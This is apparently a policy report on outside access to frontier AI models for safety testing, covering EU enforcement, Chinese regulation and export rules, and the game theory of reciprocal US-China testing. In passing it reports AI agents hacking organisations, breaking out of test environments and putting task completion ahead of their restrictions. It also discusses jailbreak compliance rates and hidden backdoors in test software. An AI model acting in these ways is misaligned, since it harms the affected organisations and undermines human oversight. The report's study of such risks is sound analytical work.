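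ENISA got access five months after the April preview. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts three months because it starts from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. Those partners had been using the model all summer, so ENISA's access was restricted but not pre-release.

OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after launching it on 3 September. That doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI is friendlier to European testers. It was already rolling Astra out to customers, so it gave up less by sharing it than Anthropic did by sharing a model reserved for vetted partners. OpenAI also let AISI test Astra before the launch, but gave ENISA access only afterwards.

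The terms of ENISA's access aren't public, and "testing" could mean either measuring what Mythos 5 can do, as AISI does, or using it to find vulnerabilities in European software so they can be fixed. The second would better fit the purpose of Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic shares the model, and Clubic's description of the EU as wanting to improve its own security.

Clubic also mistakenly called the case one of the first practical applications of Article 55, which it described as giving regulators the power to examine models directly. Article 55 imposes duties on developers. According to the European Commission, developers of the riskiest models must notify it of those models, evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Article 92 gives the power to examine models to the AI Office, not ENISA. Regnier credited the Commission's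 "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which describes negotiated access, and Anthropic had made its offer about two months before the Commission could compel anyone.

The law may still have helped bring about the agreement. When the Commission's powers began on 2 August, it said it would request access to models if necessary, and ENISA had access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks later. But Washington had lifted its licence requirement on 30 June, which could also explain the timing. The Commission has not said whether political pressure made a difference.

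### The requests for information

On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine AI developers, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about the hacking incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies weren't acting purely out of goodwill, because developers' duties under the Act had already applied for a year, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

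The AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent two sets of formal requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In the other, it asked developers about security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, rather than testing the models itself. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

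On 14 October, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), relaying his story in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in Dublin the same day that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so her speech alone doesn't establish that there was a second round.

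Judging by later reports, the Commission probably sent a second round of requests. Bloomberg's sources said that it had asked both companies in October whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November. It adds that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

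KultureGeek attributes Anthropic's incidents to a misconfiguration at Irregular, the private evaluator that was testing Anthropic's models. Admitting an outside tester, as the Code requires, therefore also exposed Anthropic to questions from the regulator, which is awkward for anyone who wants more outside testing.

By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. If so, the AI Office had not used Article 92 to demand access to either company's models, but it could if it found the answers inadequate.

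The Commission may open cases quickly and finish them slowly, judging by its record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms. The act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Action against American AI companies would also strain relations with the United States, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target them.

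### Hungary's plan for teams inside developers

Hungary wants European evaluators to start earlier than the Act clearly allows. In October it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team, or FAST, made up of EU experts. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the experts would join a developer while it was still building and testing a model, assess the model's risks and, if necessary, slow or stop its development. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that developers would have to accept them. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, citing Politico, reports that the experts would need vetting and security clearance in advance.

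In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators within the company. Its plan is voluntary, and the evaluators would lack the legal power to stop a model that Hungary's team would have. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argued on 1 December that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to take over these initiatives.

The AI Office already has a limited right to enter developers' offices. According to a Mondaq briefing, it can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates an AI system, such as a chatbot, built by the same company as the underlying model. The briefing doesn't mention a power to inspect premises when the office investigates general-purpose models themselves.

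US export law would be a harder problem for a mandatory European team in San Francisco than the wording of EU law. If the team wanted to read a model's weights, the American rule on deemed exports might require the developer to get a US licence before it could comply with EU law. An Article 92 request for weights could create the same conflict, since the US government has its strongest legal claim over that kind of access. The EU could fine the developer or bar it from the European market, but it couldn't grant the licence.

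This helps explain why Tanács also called for an international agreement. Other governments have asked for less. Finland and Estonia wrote in November that Europe needed an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, but they did not propose putting evaluators inside companies. Hungary's paper was still a basis for discussion when EU digital ministers met in Brussels in December. Several ministers called for international cooperation on AI safety at that meeting.

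### Does the power to punish bring more access?

RUSI found that developers were reluctant to let the AI Office in because it is a regulator. Tanács takes the opposite view of regulatory power, that without it governments depend on promises. The two claims are easier to compare with the earlier formula for the chance of a leak that a developer can tolerate. Let F be the expected fine for refusing access, and R the expected cost of what the regulator might do with its findings. The limit becomes:

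p = (B − D − S + F − R) / L

The limit was zero for the earlier body because its test was worth no more to the developer than the delay it caused. If that body is a regulator, and refusing it carries a 10 per cent chance of a $1 billion fine, then F is $100 million. With L still at $20 billion and R at $50 million, the limit rises to 0.25 per cent. The developer will then admit the regulator if its security is good enough.

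If the same model is unreleased and outside the law, F falls to zero, but R doesn't, because the regulator could act on what it had learned as soon as the developer launched the model. The limit is now negative, so the developer refuses. These figures are also invented, but they show how both claims could be true. The power to punish can secure access to models on the market and also discourage developers from sharing unreleased ones.

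The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no power over developers, has tested several American models before release. The European Commission first received documents that were provided voluntarily, found them inadequate, and then obtained formal replies. It hasn't said whether the replies were better. No developer is reported to have given the Commission's AI Office an unreleased model to test.

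But fear of the regulator can't explain everything. ENISA doesn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models, yet it waited months for Mythos 5. OpenAI gave ENISA access to Astra within about a week, even though ENISA could have passed its findings to the Commission in that case too. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from both AISI and ENISA, so an evaluator's lack of legal power didn't guarantee it access. AISI also has a longer record and more technical staff, so developers might prefer it to the AI Office even if the Office had no powers.

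An Article 92 request would be a much better test, because the developer would have to comply, pay a fine or go to court. Until the AI Office makes such a request, developers can only guess at the penalty for refusing. A rarely imposed fine may influence them less than its legal maximum suggests, particularly if they expect the US government to take their side.

### Mistral and other European developers

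The AI Office is a domestic regulator for European developers such as the French company Mistral. It has the same powers over Mistral as over OpenAI, but Mistral doesn't need the US government's permission to comply. For Mistral, the foreign evaluators would be AISI and the American testing office.

Mistral's public commitments don't settle whether it would admit foreign or multilateral evaluators. The Bletchley pledge, which it joined in 2023, gave a developer's home government priority in testing, which for Mistral means France. Mistral also signed the Code of Practice, which commits it to using independent evaluators for models with systemic risk but lets it choose private or public ones from any country. A developer somewhat behind the frontier might also qualify for the Code's exception for comparably safe models.

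It is less clear who tests Mistral's models before release, because the company did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 questionnaire. Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, so foreign institutes can test those without asking, but only after release.

Few other European companies work at the frontier, which limits what the EU can offer in return for access to American models. If Britain or the United States wanted to test an important European model, the AI Office could propose an exchange. Partly for this reason, Finland and Estonia asked for investment in European frontier models, describing such models as a foundation for Europe's influence over AI.

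## Whom Chinese developers let test their models

Like France's Mistral, most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, which lets anyone test them. The only outsiders publicly known to have tested Chinese models before release are Chinese, although a foreign body could have done so under a confidential agreement.

### The testers at home

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must let the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, test it. Under rules issued in 2023, the company must also assess the service's security and file details with the CAC. The regulator makes companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba submit their models for testing, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which drew on a Financial Times report in 2024. The model must answer questions,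 many of them about politics and President Xi Jinping, and officials examine its training data and safety procedures. The model may refuse at most 5 per cent of the questions, but it must reliably avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown. An employee of one company in Hangzhou said the tests took months.

Companies go through this process before they launch a service, so the CAC is the outsider most certain to see an unreleased Chinese model. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the evaluations required by the 2023 rules as focused primarily on preventing politically sensitive output. A model that avoids subjects such as Tiananmen could pass even if it could help someone attack a power grid.

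China has no equivalent legal test for dangerous capabilities. The CAC's safety framework, updated in September 2026, warns of models that deceive evaluators or hide what they can do. But according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no duties linked to a model's capability. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies either. It relies on standards, security assessments and outside testing.

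CAICT, the industry ministry's research body, does test for some of these dangers. It launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and has invited companies to register for the 2026 round, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The 2026 tests cover subjects such as the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing models. CAICT planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results.

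In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models from three companies: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Z.ai's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. ChinAI notes that CAICT has found serious risks in Chinese models but anonymises most of the results it reports. A foreign government can therefore learn that some models did badly without knowing which ones.

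An unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful output three times as often when testers tried to induce it. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent would be much less alarming than one from 20 to 60 per cent, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without the model's name. CAICT was more open about DeepSeek's R1, which it tested jointly with the payments company Ant Group. They found that 6 per cent of the model's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content risk.

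It isn't clear how many of these models CAICT saw before release. R1 was already public, and a yearly round with fixed dates seems better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether a particular one is ready for launch. But when asked about testing before release, at least one developer, Z.ai, has described working with CAICT.

CAICT recruits companies with the help of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry group. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through the alliance. They promised to red-team their models, or attack them to find weaknesses. A company can do this with its own staff, so the promise doesn't guarantee outsiders access to unreleased models.

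The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, is a coalition of existing organisations whose main job is to represent China in international discussions, Singer and colleagues explain. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, but in mid-2025 it did not test models itself and seemed to have few domestic duties. Its leaders said they had the government's support, though their exact relationship with the government was unclear.

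Several members of CnAISDA do test models, including CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some of their tests check for output that might harm China's image, while others resemble AISI's work, such as checking whether a model gives advice on making dangerous chemicals. In February 2026 the Shanghai laboratory updated its assessment of frontier risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A British official who wanted to compare methods could find counterparts through CnAISDA, but would still have to ask a developer for access to its model.

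### What the companies have said

Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by Tsinghua University researchers, has said more publicly about outside testing than any other Chinese developer. In the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 survey, it said it had worked with CAICT on "general safety issues". The deepest access it reported giving any outsider was to a helpful-only or base model, the same as OpenAI. Unlike Google DeepMind and xAI, it did not limit the number of queries. It kept no record of prompts or answers, and evaluators could publish without its approval once the model was released.

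As written, these terms are among the most generous in the survey. They would also suit someone who wanted to distil the model, but that risk matters less to a company that plans to publish the weights anyway.

Z.ai also said that outsiders had finished testing for situational awareness (whether a model can detect its circumstances, such as being under test), scheming and cyber-offence before most of its own staff could use the model. The only outside tester it named was CAICT, for general safety, so it is unclear who ran the more demanding tests. Z.ai reported no outside tests of GLM-5 in 2026, so the practice may not have lasted.

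DeepSeek states in a public document on its models and training that it conducts safety evaluations and attack tests and is developing internal systems to manage risk, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). This description is too general for a reader to check how a particular model performed. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing by DeepSeek or Alibaba in 2025, and neither company answered its 2026 questionnaire. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, so such reticence is not limited to Chinese developers.

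To measure how much nine large Chinese developers disclose, SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, looking for a specific safety result that it could match to a named model. It found one for 31 models (3.6 per cent), only nine of which had the result available by launch. No major developer had published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together for a frontier text model.

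These figures cover only published testing, and the companies may have tested many more models in private. The method also lowers the percentage, because SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's result to its smaller versions, and Chinese companies release many sizes of the same model. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Still, a foreign government can rarely learn from published documents whether anyone tested a new Chinese model for dangerous capabilities before launch.

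Some companies have recently said more about what they do before release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights in August 2026. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. All three developers seem to take cyber risks seriously, but none is reported to have asked a foreign institute to check its work.

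### What Chinese law would let a foreigner see

China controls technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. It added the first AI entries in August 2020, including speech recognition and personalised recommendations. According to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020), an exporter of a restricted technology needs a preliminary permit before it negotiates and a final one before it transfers anything. If the same procedure applied to model weights, a developer would need government approval before negotiating to give a foreign institute a copy.

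On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 23 AI entries that would bring this closer. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that passes any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations of training computation, 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the model), or a place among the world's top ten. Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints, source code and architecture design.

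No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold by 20 October, since the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. But four had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The top-ten test is much vaguer. It could rely on rankings by Chinese or foreign testing organisations, and it covers performance, usage and safety. A good safety score from a foreign evaluator might therefore help bring a model under export control, which gives developers a small reason not to seek foreign evaluation.

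The ministries also proposed rules based on a model's training data. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the rules would prohibit exporting models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, and restrict exporting those trained on "important data". Important data is, broadly, information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, and core data is even more sensitive. The developer would have to consider these rules even if it sent only the weights abroad and kept the data in China. A model trained on important data could be exempt from the restriction if, among other conditions, such data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total.

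Ordinary prompting is much easier. The Commerce Ministry told reporters that what matters is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (*商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, reprinted by IT之家, 2026). Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count, but letting foreigners use it through an API, an app or a website would not. The ministry thus clearly answered a question that American export law left unresolved in the dispute over Fable 5. Its assurance covers restricted models but doesn't clearly extend to prohibited ones.

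Two older laws restrict sending data abroad. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, a company generally has to pass a government security assessment before it sends important data out of China. Article 36 also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. AISI is neither, but the EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act, so a Chinese developer might need Beijing's permission to answer the Office's demands for training data. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, forbids sending classified material abroad without approval. A commercial model isn't automatically a state secret, but one trained on classified government files could reveal secrets in its answers.

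The table shows how these rules would probably apply to a foreign evaluator if the ministries adopted the October draft unchanged. The entry on internals is the least certain, because the ministry did not mention that kind of access in its answers.

| What the evaluator asks for | Export rules | Data and secrecy laws |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs over the internet | No licence for a restricted model; unclear for a prohibited one | Usually no obstacle, unless the answers reveal protected data |
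| A copy of the weights | Licence above any threshold; banned for models trained on core data | Approval if the weights hold classified material |
| Model internals, read through an interface | Unclear; a licence is likelier if the evaluator could learn the architecture | Same as for the weights |
| Training data | Aimed at models and methods more than at the data | Security assessment for important data; approval for state secrets |

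The proposal was still a draft on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including transfers already under way. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warns that the range of activities they must register is unsettled. Those activities include licensing weights for use abroad, so a developer that gave AISI a copy would probably have to register the transfer. Companies must state on the form who will receive the technology, what they will use it for and how secret it is, according to ChinaTalk, so officials would learn of the test before it began.

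Registration has not stopped companies from sharing models. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a social media account run by China's state broadcaster and quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster has an interest in showing that the system works, but the reported six days is a short time for this process.

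The ministries also propose automatic licences for some purposes, including open-source release, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The ministry's examples do not include safety testing, but a test by a foreign institute might still qualify if the institute and the developer treated it as joint research. Even where no licence is necessary, a developer might want to know what officials think before it lets a foreign government test its newest model. In September, a White House request was apparently enough to stop British tests, though no law forbade them.

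### Testing open models without permission

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a foreign evaluator no longer needs any of these permissions. The evaluator can run the model on its own computers, ask it anything in private, and read its activations. It can also retrain the model not to refuse requests, which produces much the same thing as a helpful-only version.

Foreign governments have tested several Chinese models. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, or trick for getting past a model's refusals. The American models it tested for comparison complied with 8 per cent. CAISI later examined the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, using its own tests and the company's published evaluations. In August 2026 AISI found that Kimi K3 could break out of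 a test environment, although it did not go on to attack other organisations, as American models had done.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. By that estimate, an open model published that month would match closed models released between December 2025 and March 2026. AISI had often tested those closed models already, so it was unlikely to find a cyber ability in a Chinese release that it had never seen.

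The lag is a less reliable guide to later models because it covers only cyber tasks, and Tencent and Moonshot have since weakened their models in that area. A new model could therefore fall further behind on AISI's cyber tests while catching up in biology or general reasoning. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson said Chinese models were reportedly narrowing the gap in cybersecurity too.

A model behind the frontier can also be more dangerous than the models ahead of it if its weights are open, because criminals can run it without the developer's filters or supervision. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. But open weights also help defenders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face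 in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

Private testers benefit as well. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, published an independent assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1. The company found version 4.1 much safer than earlier DeepSeek models, though the model sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, contrasted open models with closed ones, whose inner workings outside researchers often can't examine.

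### What a test before release would add

Foreign evaluators mainly lack time. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours of the Commerce Department's letter, but a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If AISI finds a dangerous ability the week after an open release, it can warn people. If it finds the ability three weeks earlier, the developer can still retrain the model, delay it or keep its weights private, and software companies can start repairing the vulnerabilities the model finds. Testing before release is therefore more useful for an open model than for an equally capable closed one.

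An early test could also check whether the new precautions work. Li told Bloomberg that removing material on cyberattacks from a model's training was a good but imperfect way to hinder misuse. Attackers can retrain a model on such material after its release, so an evaluator could first retrain the unreleased model on a small amount of it and see how quickly the ability returned.

Published weights also leave out much of what an evaluator might want. ChinaTalk points out that developers usually keep the training data, the steps used to prepare it and the training code private. Evaluators also don't see earlier checkpoints or the developer's internal test results, which might show whether a model scores low because of a real weakness or because the developer deliberately removed the capability.

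A developer loses less from theft if it is about to publish the model anyway. In the earlier formula, p = (B − D − S) / L, a leak three weeks before an open release takes away only three weeks' lead. Suppose that lead is worth $50 million, and an early foreign test would bring the developer $6 million more than it costs in delay. With no expected penalty from Beijing, the developer could accept up to a 12 per cent added chance of a leak, far more than in the examples for closed models. An expected penalty of $6 million would reduce that limit to zero.

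These figures are again invented, but they suggest that security matters less for open models than for closed ones, and that delay and official disapproval matter more. The benefit is also small, because foreign institutes will test an open model after release whether or not the developer cooperates, and a developer that wants only their findings can wait and read them then.

That calculation changes when the developer keeps the weights private. By November 2026 Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, although Qwen had been one of the most downloaded open model families in the world. Baidu had also launched ERNIE 5.0 as a closed model, and ByteDance has generally kept its main Doubao models closed. Z.ai and DeepSeek were still publishing weights in the second half of 2026.

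The proposed export rules might push more companies towards open release or towards selling access through an API. Automatic licences for open-source release would make publishing easier, and the ministries would leave technology already in the public domain uncontrolled, which ChinaTalk sees as a reason to hurry to release models before the rules take effect. But a company that sells access through an API wouldn't need a licence. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), well above the size at which the controls would apply.

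Foreign evaluators need Alibaba's consent to do anything with the new Qwen beyond prompting the version on sale, much as they do with a commercial American model. Alibaba has not said whether it would give that consent to anyone, Chinese or foreign.

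## Whether American and Chinese developers would admit each other's evaluators

No American or Chinese developer has publicly reported letting evaluators from the other country test an unreleased model. Testers from a rival state are the hardest for a developer to admit, because it has to treat them as possible thieves. But each government has reason to fear accidents with the other country's models, and the two have held talks about AI since 2024.

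### What a hostile evaluator learns

If a Chinese government laboratory tested whether an American model could break into the software that runs a power grid, it would learn what the model can do, which prompts and tools bring out its best performance, and where it fails. AISI would learn the same things from such a test, but a rival has more uses for that information.

A rival may benefit most from the methods for getting the best performance from a model, because it can apply them to its own models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks. It is valuable in evaluations, and some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions. Bucknall and colleagues also warn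 that a numerical test of a dangerous ability could help someone build that ability, since engineers could score each new version of their model and keep the changes that raised the score.

A government that knew a model's weaknesses could exploit them for as long as people in the other country relied on the model. If a Chinese laboratory found ten ways past an American model's safeguards and reported only seven, the developer would fix seven and overestimate its defences, while Chinese intelligence could use the other three. The laboratory could also exaggerate a danger to delay a competitor's launch. A developer would therefore have to check everything a rival told it, which would make the test less useful.

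The tester gives away information too. A question about an obscure step in making a nerve agent may reveal that the tester's government knows the step matters, and a long series of questions about water pumps may reveal which attack it fears. A government can protect itself by holding back its best questions, but the test then measures less, as it does when the developer protects itself.

Visiting evaluators could also do damage. Joint testing may require privileged access to the model and the testing systems, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that someone could compromise either. For example, a visitor might hide a backdoor in test software that the developer keeps using.

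AISI already publishes some of what a tester would learn, such as results from its Zero Energy network. A visiting tester would mainly gain details a public report can leave out.

### Reciprocity as a game

Each side might accept these risks in return for the same access to the other's models. The table shows the choice as a simple game with invented payoffs, where higher is better. Each country's developers and government count as one player, and the first number in each cell is the American payoff.

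| | China admits American testers | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **United States admits Chinese testers** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States refuses** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China admits American testers, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by admitting Chinese ones and 4 by refusing. If China refuses, the United States gets 0 by admitting and 2 by refusing. Refusing is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries refuse and get 2, although each would get 3 if they admitted each other's testers.

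Now suppose that strict limits on visitors reduce what a country can gain by testing the other's models while closing its own, so that the 4 falls to 2.5. Let q be the probability that the other side admits. The expected payoffs are:

Admit: 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q

Refuse: 2.5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 0.5q

Admitting is better when 3q is larger than 2 + 0.5q, or when q is above 0.8, so each side should admit only if it thinks the other is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same. A credible promise would now be enough, because a side that expects the other to admit does best by admitting too. With the original payoffs, refusing is better even if the other side's promise is completely credible.

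The same limits might also reduce the loss for a side that admits evaluators when the other does not. If that side's payoff rose from 0 to 1, the required probability would fall from 80 to about 67 per cent.

The leading country has more to lose, however, because the other side's testers learn more from its models than its own testers learn in return. If mutual testing were worth only 2.6 to the United States, it would have to be about 95 per cent sure that China would admit its testers before it admitted China's. If mutual testing were worth less than 2.5, it would refuse even if it were certain.

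A developer that plans to publish its weights has little to offer in an exchange, because American evaluators could run the model themselves a few weeks later and because AISI found the leading open models months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. But such a developer also gives up little by allowing an early look, so it might admit American testers without asking for much in return. Access to Alibaba's closed Qwen model would be worth more in an exchange, though Alibaba would risk more by granting it.

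Both countries keep releasing models, so they would play this game many times. With the original payoffs, a side that refuses while the other admits gets 4 instead of 3 in that round. If the other side then refuses permanently, the side that refused first gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. On average, it loses more than it gains if the chance of another round is always above 50 per cent.

This punishment works only if each side can tell when the other has cheated. Each would notice if its testers were turned away, but might not notice if the other kept a few jailbreaks secret. Even sincere promises may also not last. The White House objected to testers from Britain, an ally, in September 2026 and had withdrawn the objection by mid-October.

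### The accusation against Moonshot

The dispute over Kimi K3 gives some idea of how far the two countries are from 80 per cent. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI presented the model on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3.

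Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had built a platform for copying American models on a large scale, and that it switched quickly between access methods to avoid detection. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, he also accused the company of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand. @IT's *AIにもサプライチェーン管理が必要？* (2026) notes that he gave no source or technical grounds.

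Outsiders did find signs of a link to Anthropic's models. In a screenshot that spread online, K3 called itself Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them.

But this doesn't show that Moonshot used Fable 5. In February, months before Fable 5 existed, Anthropic had already accused the company of having more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts. K3 could have learned the name from older Claude models, or from Claude's answers that other people had posted online.

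The timing raises further doubts. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports scepticism that anyone could have distilled Fable on a large scale in the 15 days between its release on 1 July and K3's launch. That count leaves out the three days in June when Fable 5 was on sale before the Commerce Department's order. Even 18 days seems short for collecting Fable's answers, training on them and checking the result, though a developer can add such answers late in a model's training.

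Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers complained of a lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. Moonshot, Anthropic and the Chinese embassy had not commented when ASCII.jp published its story. Beijing had earlier dismissed similar complaints from American companies as groundless.

No one can tell from the weights whether the accusation is true, because they don't come with a record of the training data. Moonshot's records might settle it, but the company has little reason to show them to its accusers. The accusation reduces trust whether or not it is true, and may lead American developers to conclude that Chinese testers would copy their models, and Chinese developers that American officials would use a test to build a case against them.

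In September 2025, well before K3, Anthropic announced that it would stop serving companies majority-owned by businesses based in China, wherever they operated. It would be strange for Anthropic to give a Chinese government laboratory access to an unreleased model while refusing to sell a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore access to a released one.

If Anthropic's figures are right, though, evaluator access would be a poor way to distil a model. With a hypothetical limit of 50,000 prompts, a tester would get about 1.5 per cent as many exchanges as Anthropic attributes to Moonshot. Those prompts might be more useful if the tester had a version of the model without safeguards, but a company that can open hundreds of fake accounts has little need to pose as an evaluator.

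Chinese officials have complaints of their own. In a July call with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Vice Premier He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures, according to a readout by the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in TTNews (2026). It is unclear whether he meant controls on AI.

On 16 November, two days before Trump was due to meet Xi at a summit in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent, on his return, described American laboratories' technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An administration with this view is unlikely to let Chinese testers study American models closely.

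### What the two governments have discussed

American officials were more willing to talk with China about AI than to give Chinese testers access to models. Bucknall and colleagues record that the two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that their leaders agreed that November to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). That lead also gives the United States more to lose by admitting Chinese testers.

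He Lifeng and Bessent led a new round of talks on AI in September, alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

After Xi visited the White House later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would start or define the incidents it would cover (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). In mid-November it was still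 unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

A channel for reporting AI incidents doesn't require access to models, but it depends on companies telling their own governments what went wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share with each other.

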